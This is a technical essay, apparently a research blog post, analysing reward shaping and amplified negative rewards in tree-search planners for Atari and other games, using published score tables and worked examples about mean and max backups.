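There is a way of adding rewards that steers a program without altering what counts as the best play. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the conditions for it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from a state s to a state s′:

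F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every path that starts at s₀, so it can't affect the choice between them. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining term, for the last state, approaches zero on an endless path if the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can remove this term by giving every final state a potential of 0. The extra reward then leaves the set of best policies exactly the same.

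Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any transformation of the reward other than adding a potential-based term or making a positive linear change may make a worse policy optimal under the new reward, unless the designer knows more about the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes the classic example of what goes wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal. With a potential, the program loses as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so a full circle gives no net reward.

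Amplifying negative rewards makes the planner avoid harmless detours that involve a temporary loss. Amplification is equivalent to leaving gains unchanged and adding (α − 1)r to each negative reward r, so a loss and an equal gain on the next step no longer nearly cancel out. For example, a player who drops a coin worth 1 point and picks it up on the next step has lost almost nothing, but with α = 50,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the planner values the episode at −50,000 + 0.99. The bicycle program had the opposite problem, taking a pointless detour because its rewards for the round trip added up to a gain.

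A potential could have addressed Bandres and colleagues' original complaint that the games penalize a lost life too little or not at all. If Φ is 200 points for each life the player has left, then with three lives at the root and paths of 20 steps, keeping all of them adds 0.99²⁰ × 600 − 600 = −109 to the return, and losing one adds 0.99²⁰ × 400 − 600 = −273. The planner would treat a death as a loss of 164 points, so it would give up a life for 200 points but not for one alien.

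Such a planner gains nothing by stalling, because a death on step 10 and a death on step 11 leave the same number of lives at step 20. The potential is also 0 when the game is over, as the theorem requires, so a search that reached the end of the game on every path would add −600 to all of them, and the potential would not affect its choice. But under amplification, even a planner that searched to the end of the game would still not open the 1,000-point room.

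This solution requires somebody to decide that a life is worth 200 points. Klassen suggests in his slides that the potential should estimate how much reward the state will lead to, which is sound advice, but a planner without training has no such estimate. Rollout IW(1) also has rollouts that stop at different depths. A potential of 600 is discounted to 571 after 5 steps and 491 after 20, so the planner would favour rollouts that stop early unless the program corrected for it. Using α = 50,000 is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the game.

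### Why "risk aversion" is a loose name

Bandres and colleagues rightly put "risk averse" in quotation marks. The planner chooses path B's 4.95 over path A's 8.97, but the simulator has no gambles, so even a person who is risk averse in the economist's sense would choose A.

The planner's behaviour is closer to loss aversion, the behavioural economists' term for giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion doesn't require a gamble, only a reference point that separates losses from gains. The resulting choices depend on where that point lies and whether a person counts a win and a loss separately or together. The planner's choices depend on the same two things, but its factor would be extraordinary in a person.

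The term "risk-averse" is partly justified. The simulator is deterministic, but the planner has no information about what happens beyond the end of its tree, and a lost life is often a sign of worse to come. Avoiding losses within the tree is therefore a rough precaution against losses beyond it. But α doesn't measure that danger; it stays at 50,000 whether the player is one step from disaster or a lost point has no further consequences.

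## What the Atari experiments found

Two papers each report a planner's scores with and without risk aversion. Bandres and colleagues tested Rollout IW(1) with their hand-designed screen features in 58 games, with either half a second or 32 seconds per decision, and averaged each score over five runs. Dittadi and colleagues tested VAE-IW in 47 games, at half a second per decision. VAE-IW is Rollout IW(1) with the 4,500 learned features, which come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They trained one network per game, on 15,000 screens that Rollout IW(1) had collected.

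Risk aversion was a side issue in both papers. One introduced a new way of searching and the other a new set of features, and neither examines why the rule raised scores in some games and lowered them in others. But the published tables are detailed enough to work out part of the answer. Here are nine of the games, with the score without risk aversion followed by the score with it:

| Game | Rollout IW(1), 0.5 s | Rollout IW(1), 32 s | VAE-IW, 0.5 s |
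|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 3,375 → 15,970 | 8,390 → 26,875 | 1,890 → 3,393 |
| Road Runner | 2,360 → 31,140 | 37,080 → 44,020 | 4,720 → 2,980 |
| Atlantis | 64,200 → 122,220 | 151,120 → 134,660 | 40,620 → 1,977,520 |
| Centipede | 36,980 → 56,328 | 65,163 → 92,353 | 22,020 → 428,452 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9,178 → 15,115 | 19,667 → 23,033 | 20,161 → 17,930 |
| Video Pinball | 203,765 → 216,469 | 382,295 → 378,815 | 462,619 → 373,914 |
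| Space Invaders | 2,628 → 1,149 | 1,980 → 2,533 | 1,962 → 2,574 |
| Pong | −7.4 → −4.2 | 17.6 → 15.2 | 9.2 → 4.2 |
| Pitfall | −81 → −303 | −131 → −723 | 0 → −5.6 |

Bandres and colleagues used Space Invaders to motivate the rule, but with half a second of planning time, the rule cut the score in that game by more than half.

### How often scores rose

With half a second per decision, the RA variant of Rollout IW(1) scored higher than the plain planner in 40 games and lower in 17. They tied in Elevator Action, where neither scored anything. With 32 seconds, the RA variant scored higher in 36 games and lower in 21. The RA variant of VAE-IW scored higher in 31 games, lower in 15 and the same in one. The wins and the tie together make up the 68% of games in which Dittadi and colleagues report an "equal or higher" score.

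A sign test gives a rough idea of whether such a split could be luck. It ignores the size of each difference and looks only at which version scored higher. If risk aversion made no difference, each version would be equally likely to come out ahead in any game, and the 46 untied VAE-IW games would behave like 46 coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 15, in either direction, would be

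p = 2 × [C(46, 31) + C(46, 32) + … + C(46, 46)] / 2⁴⁶ ≈ 0.026

where C(46, k) is the number of ways to pick k games out of 46. For Rollout IW(1), the same calculation gives about 0.003 at half a second and 0.06 at 32 seconds. So the rule probably does help more often than it hurts, and the evidence is better for short searches. The test treats the games as independent, though, and many of them are close relatives (a lot of Atari games are about shooting things that come down the screen), so the true evidence is somewhat weaker than these numbers suggest.

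The typical gain is modest. At half a second, both versions of Rollout IW(1) have positive scores in 48 of the 58 games, and the median change across those games is an increase of about 14%. For VAE-IW, the median increase across 44 such games is about 23%. The thirteenfold rise in Road Runner and the 49-fold rise in Atlantis are far above these medians.

Risk aversion slightly increased the number of games in which the planner matched human players. At half a second, plain Rollout IW(1) matched the human in 19 of 49 games and the RA variant in 22. Risk aversion raised the planner to human level in Alien, Demon Attack, Q*bert, Road Runner and Tennis, but dropped it below human level in Space Invaders and Time Pilot. At 32 seconds, the count rose from 34 to 35.

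Risk aversion matters more in the comparison with DQN. In Bandres and colleagues' main table, the planner with both risk aversion and subscoring outscored DQN in 26 of the 49 games. The plain planner, which is fairer to compare with DQN by their own standard, won 16 games, lost 32 and tied one. With risk aversion alone, the planner won 21 and lost 28. A reader who sees only the main table would conclude that planning did slightly better than DQN, but the plain planner did much worse.

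### Long games and the cap on actions

The enormous VAE-IW scores come from experiments in which Dittadi and colleagues stopped every run after 15,000 actions. That is about 62 minutes of game time at four actions per second, and a little over two hours of computation at half a second of planning per action. The RA variant reached this cap at least once in eight games, including Atlantis, Centipede, Demon Attack and Up'n Down. According to the same table, the plain planner reached it in two.

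Some Atari games last as long as the player survives, so a planner that rarely dies can keep collecting points until the run reaches its cap. If all ten Atlantis runs reached the cap, the RA variant scored about 132 points per action. At that rate, the plain planner's 40,620 points would take about 77 seconds to score. The rate probably isn't constant over an hour, but the RA variant may have scored more just by surviving longer, without playing any better from moment to moment.

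The size of the gain therefore also depends on the cap. With a cap of 1,500 actions, the factor in Atlantis might have been about 5, and with no cap it might have been much larger than 49. The capped scores are best read as lower bounds.

In such games, risk aversion was worth more than a great deal of extra thinking time. Dittadi and colleagues also ran the plain planner with 32 seconds per decision, which is 64 times as long:

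| Game | Plain, 0.5 s | Plain, 32 s | RA variant, 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 40,620 | 49,500 | 1,977,520 |
| Demon Attack | 9,656 | 5,397 | 285,868 |
| Up'n Down | 35,964 | 91,592 | 762,453 |
| Centipede | 22,020 | 166,245 | 428,452 |
| Asteroids | 772 | 1,158 | 12,647 |

In the Atari experiments, the extra time allowed more rollouts but not longer ones, so the rollouts still ended too early to include the points that a lost life would have earned later.

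### Death penalty or amplification?

Neither paper separates the effect of the death penalty from that of amplification. A direct test would compare four versions of the planner: one with neither change, one with only the death penalty, one with only amplification, and one with both. Nobody ran the two versions with a single change. But Atari games score losses in different ways, which allows an indirect test.

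In the five games in the last table, the player can lose lives but never points, so only a death penalty can have changed the planner's choices. The same is true of Q*bert, Road Runner and James Bond, where Rollout IW(1) made its largest gains at half a second (James Bond rose from 450 to 10,760). The biggest improvements in both papers therefore came in games where the amplification factor has no effect.

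This also makes it almost certain that Dittadi and colleagues used a death penalty. Without one, the differences in Atlantis, Demon Attack, Up'n Down, Centipede and Asteroids would have to be due to chance, even though each is sixteenfold or more and all are in the same direction.

Games that do take points away tell the other half of the story. In eight of the 58 games, at least one of the planners that Bandres and colleagues ran on the screen features finished with a negative average: Double Dunk, Fishing Derby, Ice Hockey, Pitfall, Pong, Private Eye, Skiing and Tennis. These games certainly contain negative rewards, so they are where amplification ought to show its value. Leaving out ties, the RA variants did as follows:

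| Comparison | Eight games with negative totals | All other games |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout IW(1), 0.5 s | 2 better, 6 worse | 38 better, 11 worse |
| Rollout IW(1), 32 s | 2 better, 6 worse | 34 better, 15 worse |
| VAE-IW, 0.5 s | 3 better, 5 worse | 28 better, 10 worse |

Across the three comparisons, risk aversion lowered the score 71% of the time in the eight games with negative totals and 26% of the time in the other games. Five of the eight are sports games in which the opponent's points count against the player and nobody can die, so the death penalty never applies.

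Tennis and Boxing, however, provide some evidence that amplification helps. The Tennis score rose from −18.6 to −5.4 at half a second and from −2.2 to 14.8 at 32 seconds, while the Boxing score rose from 75.4 to 99.2 and from 79.4 to 100. Neither game has lives, so if these gains are real, amplification must have caused them. But with subscoring added, the risk-averse planner scored only 78.6 and 80.2 in Boxing, and in Tennis at 32 seconds it scored −3.4, slightly worse than the plain planner. In VAE-IW, the Tennis score fell from 5.2 to 4.1.

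Most likely, the death penalty produced most of the benefit and amplification contributed little or did some harm. A planner with the penalty and α = 1 for ordinary losses might have scored better than either version in the tables. This would be easy to test.

In Pitfall, the two changes may work against each other. The player loses points by falling into holes or running into logs, and can also lose a life without losing points. A plain planner has no reason to give up points to save a life. The RA variant counts a death as 10 lost points, so it will give up a few points to prevent one, but each life it saves gives it more time to lose more points. This could explain why its score fell at both time budgets, although neither paper examined what the planner did.

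A penalty for dying also helps only if the search finds the deaths. With half a second per decision, the penalty barely raised Rollout IW(1)'s score in Breakout, from 82.4 to 86.2. The tenfold difference appeared only with 32 seconds per decision. VAE-IW's score rose from 13.0 to 45.7 with half a second, but it started much lower.

### Which effects repeat

The 47 VAE-IW games are all among the 58 that Bandres and colleagues used, so one can check whether risk aversion helps the same games with both sets of features. Setting aside one tie in each study leaves 45 games at half a second per decision:

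- In 24 games the score rose with both feature sets.
- In 5 games it fell with both: Bowling, Freeway, Pitfall, Private Eye and Skiing.
- In 9 games it rose with the hand-designed features and fell with the learned ones: Gravitar, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Road Runner, Star Gunner, Tennis and Video Pinball.
- In 7 games it fell with the hand-designed features and rose with the learned ones: Double Dunk, Fishing Derby, Frostbite, Ice Hockey, Space Invaders, Time Pilot and Up'n Down.

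The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect in 29 of 45 games. Because both found mostly positive effects, they would agree in 26 or 27 games even if their results were otherwise unrelated. So the direction in one study barely helps predict the direction in the other.

The larger gains were more likely to recur with the learned features. Among the games that both studies cover, scores rose by more than half in 14 with the hand-designed features, and 12 of those games also improved with the learned ones. The exceptions are Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Much of the disagreement is in games where the original change was small, and a good part of it is probably noise.

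Three games give a sense of how much noise there is. Bowling and Freeway have no lives and never subtract points. In Skiing every reward is negative and there are no lives either, so amplification multiplies every return by the same number. Risk aversion cannot affect the planner's choices in any of them (unless the program counts the end of the game as a death). The scores moved anyway:

| Game | Rollout IW(1), 0.5 s | Rollout IW(1), 32 s | VAE-IW, 0.5 s |
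|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 47.6 → 44.2 | 45.8 → 49.0 | 64.6 → 54.4 |
| Freeway | 2.8 → 2.0 | 12.6 → 11.2 | 6.2 → 5.3 |
| Skiing | −15,739 → −16,007 | −16,477 → −15,244 | −9,665 → −10,047 |

Changes of 5 to 15% are evidently noise, and in a low-scoring game even a 29% change can be chance. Ten of the 40 gains that Rollout IW(1) made at half a second are smaller than 10%. But the VAE-IW sign test counts these three games as losses, although the rule could not have caused them. Without these games, the split is 31 to 12 and the probability falls to about 0.005.

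Two runs of a deterministic game can go quite differently because the planner, Rollout IW(1), picks actions at random during its rollouts. Neither paper gives the spread between runs. For VAE-IW, the averages with risk aversion come from ten runs and those without it from five. This doesn't favour either version, but it makes the averages without risk aversion less reliable. If single runs vary equally in both versions, the standard error of those averages is about 1.4 times as large.

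A single good run can dominate an average of five. In Private Eye with 32 seconds, plain Rollout IW(1) averaged 3,157 and the RA variant −300, but one lucky run could account for the whole difference. Five runs averaging 3,157 add up to about 15,800 points, and when Ayton and Asai later ran VAE-IW 50 times per game, their best score in Private Eye was 15,100 and their average was 1,004. In Montezuma's Revenge, the apparent advantage of risk aversion may also come from one run. Bandres and colleagues note that only their risk-averse planners scored above zero there at half a second, but the average was just 100 points. VAE-IW scored nothing in that game even with risk aversion.

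The Space Invaders result may be partly luck as well. The plain planner scored 2,628 with half a second of planning but only 1,980 with 32 seconds, and it is hard to see why more planning would lower the score. In the other two comparisons, risk aversion raised the score by about 30%.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the VAE-IW results. Asterix, the one tie, ended at exactly 999,500 points in both versions and in nearly every other variant that Dittadi and colleagues tried, so the game's counter seems to stop there and the tie doesn't show whether either version is better. For three games, they also report two different scores for what should be the same plain planner at 32 seconds. In Crazy Climber, for example, the score is 731,867 in one table and 129,840 in another.

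### Later width-based planners

Ayton and Asai could have done a much better test of risk-averse rewards, but they used them in every configuration, so their results cannot show what the rule contributes. Their planner, Olive, improves on VAE-IW by retraining the feature network between games. They also re-ran Rollout IW(1) and VAE-IW, with 50 runs of each of 55 games.

They do show how much the scores depend on the set-up. Both columns below are for Rollout IW(1) with risk aversion:

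| Game | 2018 scores, 5 runs | Re-run by Ayton and Asai, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 15,970 | 1,543 |
| James Bond | 10,760 | 338 |
| Road Runner | 31,140 | 13,268 |
| Breakout | 86.2 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,149 | 2,761 |
| Asterix | 46,100 | 919,580 |
| Up'n Down | 34,668 | 834,351 |

In Q*bert and James Bond, two of the main examples of the benefit of risk aversion, Ayton and Asai's re-run of the planner scored less with the risk-averse rule than the 2018 planner had scored without it. This doesn't refute the 2018 comparison, because the conditions differed. Ayton and Asai allowed 100 simulator calls per decision instead of half a second, because a time limit makes scores depend on the computer's speed. They also removed controls that do nothing in a given game and used a different discount factor. But the result does mean that readers can't count on a fivefold gain in Q*bert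 from another implementation.

Ayton and Asai's results also suggest that many of the earlier differences would not pass a stricter test. They counted a win only if a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of individual runs, found a difference at the 5% level. By average score alone, Olive beat their re-run VAE-IW in 32 games and lost in 20. Under the stricter test, it won 20 and lost 13, so more than a third of the differences in average score were not significant, even with 50 runs on each side. The proportion would presumably be higher with five.

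Comparisons between planners and learning programs also used risk aversion. Dittadi and colleagues compared the risk-averse version of their planner, VAE-IW, with Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN, and with π-IW, a width-based planner in which a trained network guides the rollouts. Rainbow was best in 20 games, VAE-IW in 19 and π-IW in 12. Risk aversion turned VAE-IW's losses to Rainbow into wins in Atlantis, Demon Attack and Asteroids. By average score, Olive beat π-IW by 30 games to 22, DQN by 31 to 17 and EfficientZero by 18 to 7. These comparisons weren't on equal terms, because Olive could try out moves in the emulator before making them, while DQN had to play from the screen without looking ahead.

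These figures date from 2018 to 2022, so they are useful now as evidence about the rule, not as a guide to how well programs play Atari. Learning programs had already passed the human benchmark by 2020, when Badia and colleagues published Agent57, but they needed a lot of practice. Citing that work, Ayton and Asai say that success in a game like Montezuma's Revenge can take up to 10 billion interactions, whereas they allowed Olive 100,000 simulator calls for training.

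## How averaging, chance and sampling change the effect

The Atari planners played games without chance and followed the best path they found. With the same factor of 50,000, a planner that averages its rollouts or plays a game with chance may run away from a danger it could easily avoid. It may also accept a danger because none of its rollouts happened to hit it.

### Averaging in moves the planner would never make

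Suppose 100 rollouts pass through a node. In 99 of them nothing happens, and in one the player steps off a ledge and dies, for a reward of −500,000. (The examples in this section leave out the discount factor.) A mean backup gives the node a value of −500,000 / 100 = −5,000. A max backup gives it 0, because the player can choose not to step off.

With a mean backup, the planner would choose to go somewhere else and earn nothing, even if each of the 99 harmless rollouts collected 5,000 points, because the average would still be −50.

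The earlier formula for a path, V = G − αL, also works for a mean backup if G and L are averages over all the rollouts through a node. Suppose action A leads to a room with a 5-point prize and a trap with a 1-point penalty, while action B leads to a room with a 1-point prize and no trap. If nine of ten rollouts through A end at the prize and one ends at the trap, the average gain is 4.5 and the average loss is 0.1.

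| α | A, mean backup | A, max backup | B, either backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 50,000 | −4,995.5 | 5 | 1 |

With a mean backup, the planner switches to B once α exceeds 35. With a max backup it chooses A at any α.

The figure of 35 depends partly on the game and partly on how the rollouts were distributed by chance. In a state with two buttons, one harmless and one that loses a point, random rollouts press the bad button half the time, so with α = 50,000 the state's mean value is −25,000. If the controller had eight more buttons that did the same as the harmless one, the mean would be −5,000, even though the player is equally safe in both cases. Removing idle controls from a game, as Ayton and Asai did, would therefore make a mean-backup planner more cautious near a danger, but would only save a max-backup planner some computation.

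Longer rollouts have a similar effect. If one of 18 actions is fatal on every step beside the ledge, a one-step random rollout ends in death 6% of the time and a ten-step one 44% of the time. The mean value of standing there falls from about −28,000 to −218,000, even though a player who avoids the fatal action can stand there indefinitely.

UCT reduces this problem over time, because it sends a shrinking share of its rollouts to bad actions. But it has to try every action once, and a single fatal rollout lowers the parent's average by 500,000 / N, where N is the number of rollouts through the parent. It takes 100,000 rollouts to reduce that drop to 5 points, and Ayton and Asai's planner had only 100 simulator calls per decision.

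In *Confidence Backup Updates for Aggregating MDP State Values in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bnaya, Palombo and colleagues make a general argument against using the mean. They argue that trying a poor action helps the planner find the best one, but that its rewards shouldn't count toward the node's value because the planner won't take that action. Without amplification, counting them causes an error of at most a few points in most games, but amplifying negative rewards can make the error larger than any gain in the tree.

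### The cowardly Mario planner

Emil Juul Jacobsen, Rasmus Greve and Julian Togelius ran into this problem in 2014 without amplifying negative rewards. They wrote a Monte Carlo tree search planner for a clone of Super Mario Bros., in which Mario must run right, across gaps and past enemies. Togelius (2014) describes their first version as short-sighted and "somewhat cowardly". Mario hesitated in front of pipes and cannons, and in an earlier version in front of holes, instead of jumping. They hypothesized that jumping had a worse average result than doing nothing, even though its best result was much better.

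The planner's scoring shows how easily this can happen. A rollout had about six random moves. *Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent* (Schäfer, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that re-implements the planner, reports that a rollout scored 1 for winning the level, 0 for losing it, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on how far Mario had moved. On this scale, standing still scored 0.5 and running right at full speed scored nearly 1.

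Suppose a share f of the rollouts after a jump end in death and the survivors all run at full speed. The jump then averages 1 − f, which beats standing still only if f is below one half. Survivors who press random buttons will be slower. If they average 0.75, the jump beats standing still only if fewer than a third of the rollouts die. Random rollouts can easily die more often than that at a gap that a competent player clears every time.

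Amplifying losses would make the gap almost impossible for Mario to pass. Compared with standing still, a death loses 0.5 and a full-speed run gains 0.5. If the program multiplied the loss by 50,000, one fatal rollout in 50,000 would be enough to keep Mario in front of the gap.

The three authors' remedy was to mix the two backups:

value = Q × (value of the best child) + (1 − Q) × (mean)

Togelius gives a weight Q of about 0.2, whereas Schäfer reports 0.125 from the original paper. This difference could change Mario's action. If jumping has a mean of 0.4 and a best child worth 1, its mixed value is 0.52 with a weight of 0.2, so Mario would jump, but only 0.475 with a weight of 0.125, so he would stand still.

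Accounts of how well the mixed backup worked also differ. Togelius writes that it made Mario more assertive and scored better than the baseline. Schäfer says the original paper found that it let the planner search deeper but made it more reckless, and brought no significant improvement unless other changes were added. In his own test on 100 levels, each about 3,100 units long, the planner got 2,630 units on average with the mixed backup and 2,696 without it.

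That test is weak evidence about cowardice, however, because Schäfer's planner ends each search by following the path to the best or furthest position it has found. The averages only influence where it searches, so a low average can't directly stop Mario from jumping. His version with all the original improvements also reached only 294 units, which suggests that it differs from the 2014 planner in some important way.

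A mixed backup would do little to help a planner with amplified losses. If a node has a mean of −5,000 and its best child is worth 5, putting a 20% weight on the best child gives −3,999. The weight would have to exceed 99.9% to make the node's value positive, which is almost the same as a max backup. Mixing had some success in Mario because a death could subtract only half a point.

Averaging also helps when controls are unreliable. The three authors replaced 20% of the chosen actions with random ones and compared their planner with A*, a search method that looks for a single best path. Some versions of the planner had matched A* on the standard levels. With the random actions, A* lost about two thirds of its performance, while the tree search planner lost much less.

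The two planners differ in more than how they back up values, but the result makes sense. If Mario's actions are sometimes replaced by random ones, standing next to a hole is dangerous, and an average over random moves includes some of that danger, though it overstates it. If one of 16 button combinations is fatal, Mario dies on a given step with probability 1/16 in a random rollout, but only 1/80 when a random action replaces the player's choice a fifth of the time.

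### Ignoring losses that have an easy alternative

Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, tackled the same excessive caution differently. They used GVG-AI, a framework where a program plays many small video games without knowing the rules beforehand. The program has 40 milliseconds per move, and a game it hasn't won after 2,000 moves counts as lost. Their planner used a mean backup, and its basic scoring added 10 million to the game score for a won position and subtracted 10 million for a lost one.

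In Frogs, one of the games, a frog must cross a road and a river. The trucks move at constant speed and are easy to avoid, but random rollouts keep running into them. After a few rollouts, every move towards the road has a poor average, so staying near the start looks best. The planner can repeat that choice until the 2,000 moves run out, which also counts as a loss.

Their method, which they call loss avoidance, changes what a rollout passes up the tree:

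1. If a rollout ends in a lost position at a node it is visiting for the first time, the program doesn't back up that result.
2. It goes back to the position before the last move and tries each of the other moves once.
3. It backs up only the best of the results.
4. It keeps all the new nodes in the tree, including the lost one, with their own scores.

This amounts to a max backup over the last move of the rollout and a mean backup over the rest. If one sixth move puts the frog under a truck and another does not, the average excludes the loss. If every sixth move is fatal, the search backs the loss up the tree as usual. In a planner with amplified rewards, this would keep most of the easily avoidable deaths out of the averages, but not a death that the player can avoid only by turning back two moves earlier.

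Across sixty games, loss avoidance raised the share of wins from 30.0% to 33.3%, each give or take about 1.4 points. Nearly all the gain came from two of the six sets of ten games. Wins rose from 43.3% to 52.0% in the set that includes Frogs and from 23.1% to 31.9% in another. The other four sets changed by about 2 points or less. The method also takes time, because the program has to replay the moves from the root to return to the earlier position. In Frogs, this roughly halved the number of rollouts per move.

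Soemers and colleagues don't expect the method to work against an opponent. If many continuations of a chess position lose, the opponent probably has many ways to win, so the average is informative about the position. In Frogs, the average mostly reflects how clumsy random play is.

They also tested a change that makes the planner more cautious. Before the main search, the program tries each available action a few times and discards all but those with the fewest immediate losses. This prioritizes avoiding losses, as a very large α does, but only for the next move. The share of defeats that came before the 2,000-move limit fell from 56.7% to 51.0%. The share of wins went from 31.0% to 30.0%, which is within the margin of error. In one set of ten games, early defeats fell from 16.1% of defeats to none, but the planner mostly just lost later and won no more often.

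### When chance causes the loss

In the ledge example, the fatal rollout came from a move the player could avoid. Suppose instead that the ground gives way one time in 100, whatever the player does. The planner can't choose which outcome occurs, so averaging over all of them is correct, and a max backup also averages over chance outcomes.

| Cause of the one death in 100 | Mean backup | Max backup |
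|---|---|---|
| The player's own later move | −5,000 | 0 |
| Chance | −5,000 | −5,000 |

The mean backup averages over the planner's own future moves as if they were random, so it doesn't separate danger the planner can control from danger it can't. The max backup does separate them, so with it, amplification makes the planner avoid only the danger it can't control.

How much chance of a loss it will accept is easy to work out. Let an action gain G points with probability 1 − p and lose L points with probability p, and let the alternative be worth 0. With amplification the action is worth (1 − p)G − pαL, which is positive only if

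p < G / (G + αL)

For a gain of 5 points and a loss of 1 point, the largest acceptable probability is:

| α | Largest acceptable probability of the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 |

An ordinary planner refuses the gamble only if the chance of losing is above five in six. With α = 50,000, the planner refuses it if that chance is above one in 10,000, or above one in 100,000 if the loss is a death, which counts for ten points.

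In a deterministic tree, the planner makes the same choices across a wide range of α. With chance events, however, raising α from 1,000 to 50,000 makes the planner fifty times as strict about the probability of a loss. So although α didn't need tuning for Atari, it would need some thought in a game with dice.

The planner is now risk-averse in something like the economist's sense, but only when there is a negative reward. Given a choice between a sure 40 points and an even chance of 100 points or nothing, it takes the gamble at every α, because neither option contains a loss to amplify. A planner using a risk measure such as CVaR, which averages the worst outcomes, would choose the sure 40.

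The program also has to amplify negative rewards before it averages. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search: To MC or to DP?* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2014) gives pseudocode for a max backup in which each action stores a count and the sum of its immediate rewards, and the program divides the sum by the count during backup. Suppose an action gains 5 points 99% of the time and loses 1 point otherwise. Its average reward is 4.94, which is positive, so a program that amplified after averaging would leave it unchanged. Such a program would accept nearly every gamble, even though its source code would look risk-averse. Multiplying each loss by 50,000 as it comes in gives an average of 4.95 − 500 = −495.05 instead.

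Choosing by the best whole rollout fails in games with chance for a related reason. If an action has been tried 100 times and killed the player in 99 of them, the best rollout is still the one lucky survivor. The planner would then treat luck as something it can choose. This may be why Soemers and colleagues, who also mix in the best score seen below a node, at a weight of one quarter, do so only in games that their program has classified as deterministic. It classifies them by playing five random sequences of five moves three times each and checking whether the results match. (Any game with computer-controlled characters counts as non-deterministic without a test.)

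### Too few rollouts for a rare loss

The threshold formula uses the true value of p, but the planner has to estimate p from its rollouts. The probabilities that matter at α = 50,000 are too small to estimate this way.

The gamble of 5 points against 1 is right at the threshold when the loss probability is 1 in 10,000. Its true amplified value is then about 0, but no estimate from 500 rollouts can come close to that. There is a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) that all 500 rollouts miss the loss, and the planner's estimate is then 5. If one rollout hits the loss, the estimate is (499 × 5 − 50,000) / 500, or about −95.

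The planner can also miss more serious dangers. With a loss probability of 1 in 1,000, the gamble is worth about −45 under the planner's rule, so it should refuse. But 500 rollouts miss the loss 61% of the time, and the planner then accepts. It would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing such a loss at least once, and about 30,000 if the loss probability were 1 in 10,000. If the simulator leaves out the danger, no number of rollouts will find it.

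A planner that starts a new search four times a second would also behave erratically. With 500 rollouts per search, it would sample the 1-in-10,000 loss in about one search in 20, or about once every five seconds of play. It would then abandon what it was doing, and probably resume a quarter of a second later when the next search missed the loss.

Even when the planner does see the losses, their size makes its estimates noisy. With a loss of one point, a probability of 0.01 and 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of the estimated value is

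50,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 157 points

Without amplification it would be 0.003 points. Bringing it down to 1 point would take nearly 25 million rollouts.

Suppose two actions carry this same danger, but one gains 5 points more than the other. Each loss among an action's 1,000 rollouts lowers its average by 50 points, so the planner picks whichever action happened to lose less often, and the 5 points only break ties. It picks the better action about 54.5% of the time, whereas the ordinary planner would almost always pick it. Using the same random numbers for both actions can reduce this noise, because bad luck in the simulator then affects both and cancels in the comparison.

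This noise also worsens the max backup's tendency to overestimate. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each of which usually gains 5 points but has a 0.01 probability of losing 1 point instead, and the planner tries each action 50 times. With the loss amplified, every action is worth about −495. Each action has a 61% chance of showing no loss in its 50 rollouts, so it is almost certain (99.99%) that at least one of the ten will show none. The max backup then values the state at 5. A mean backup over the same 500 rollouts would be about right on average, since it would include roughly five losses.

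Feldman and Domshlak's analysis explains the difference. A mean backup exaggerates dangers that the planner could avoid, but it is unlikely to overrate a bad action, because each sample it averages has an expected value no higher than the action's true value. A max backup overlooks dangers that the planner can't avoid, and so overrates bad actions, unless it has good estimates for every action in every state that might follow. They conclude that mean backups degrade less as the number of actions grows, especially if each action usually leads to one of a few results.

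Bnaya and colleagues tried to combine mean and max backups by measuring noise. Their backup takes the best child among those with a higher value than the parent's mean and a lower variance than the parent. If no child qualifies, it uses the mean. They tested it on a sailing problem, where the goal is to find a boat's shortest route across a 10-by-10 grid under changing wind. The estimates at the ends of rollouts had random errors of up to 90%. Their backup gave more accurate values than either the mean or the max when errors were 70% or more, but was less accurate than both when errors were small.

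With amplified losses, however, the variance test would treat the wrong children as reliable. An action whose 50 rollouts all missed the loss has a high average and no variance, so it passes both conditions. An action with one observed loss has a very high variance and is likely to fail them. Bnaya and colleagues' rule also sets the noise of a node with only one rollout to zero, so a node can count as reliable after a single rollout. Variance is a good warning sign for errors that appear in every rollout, but it doesn't reflect a rare catastrophe until one occurs in a rollout.

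### How large penalties upset UCT

UCT gives each action an exploration bonus of C × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of those visits that chose the action. The constant C has to suit the range of the returns. According to *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017), UCT consistently finds the best action with a constant of √2 times the depth if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a wider range needs a larger constant. In a tree with amplified losses, returns vary by a few points in the safe parts and by hundreds of thousands in the dangerous ones.

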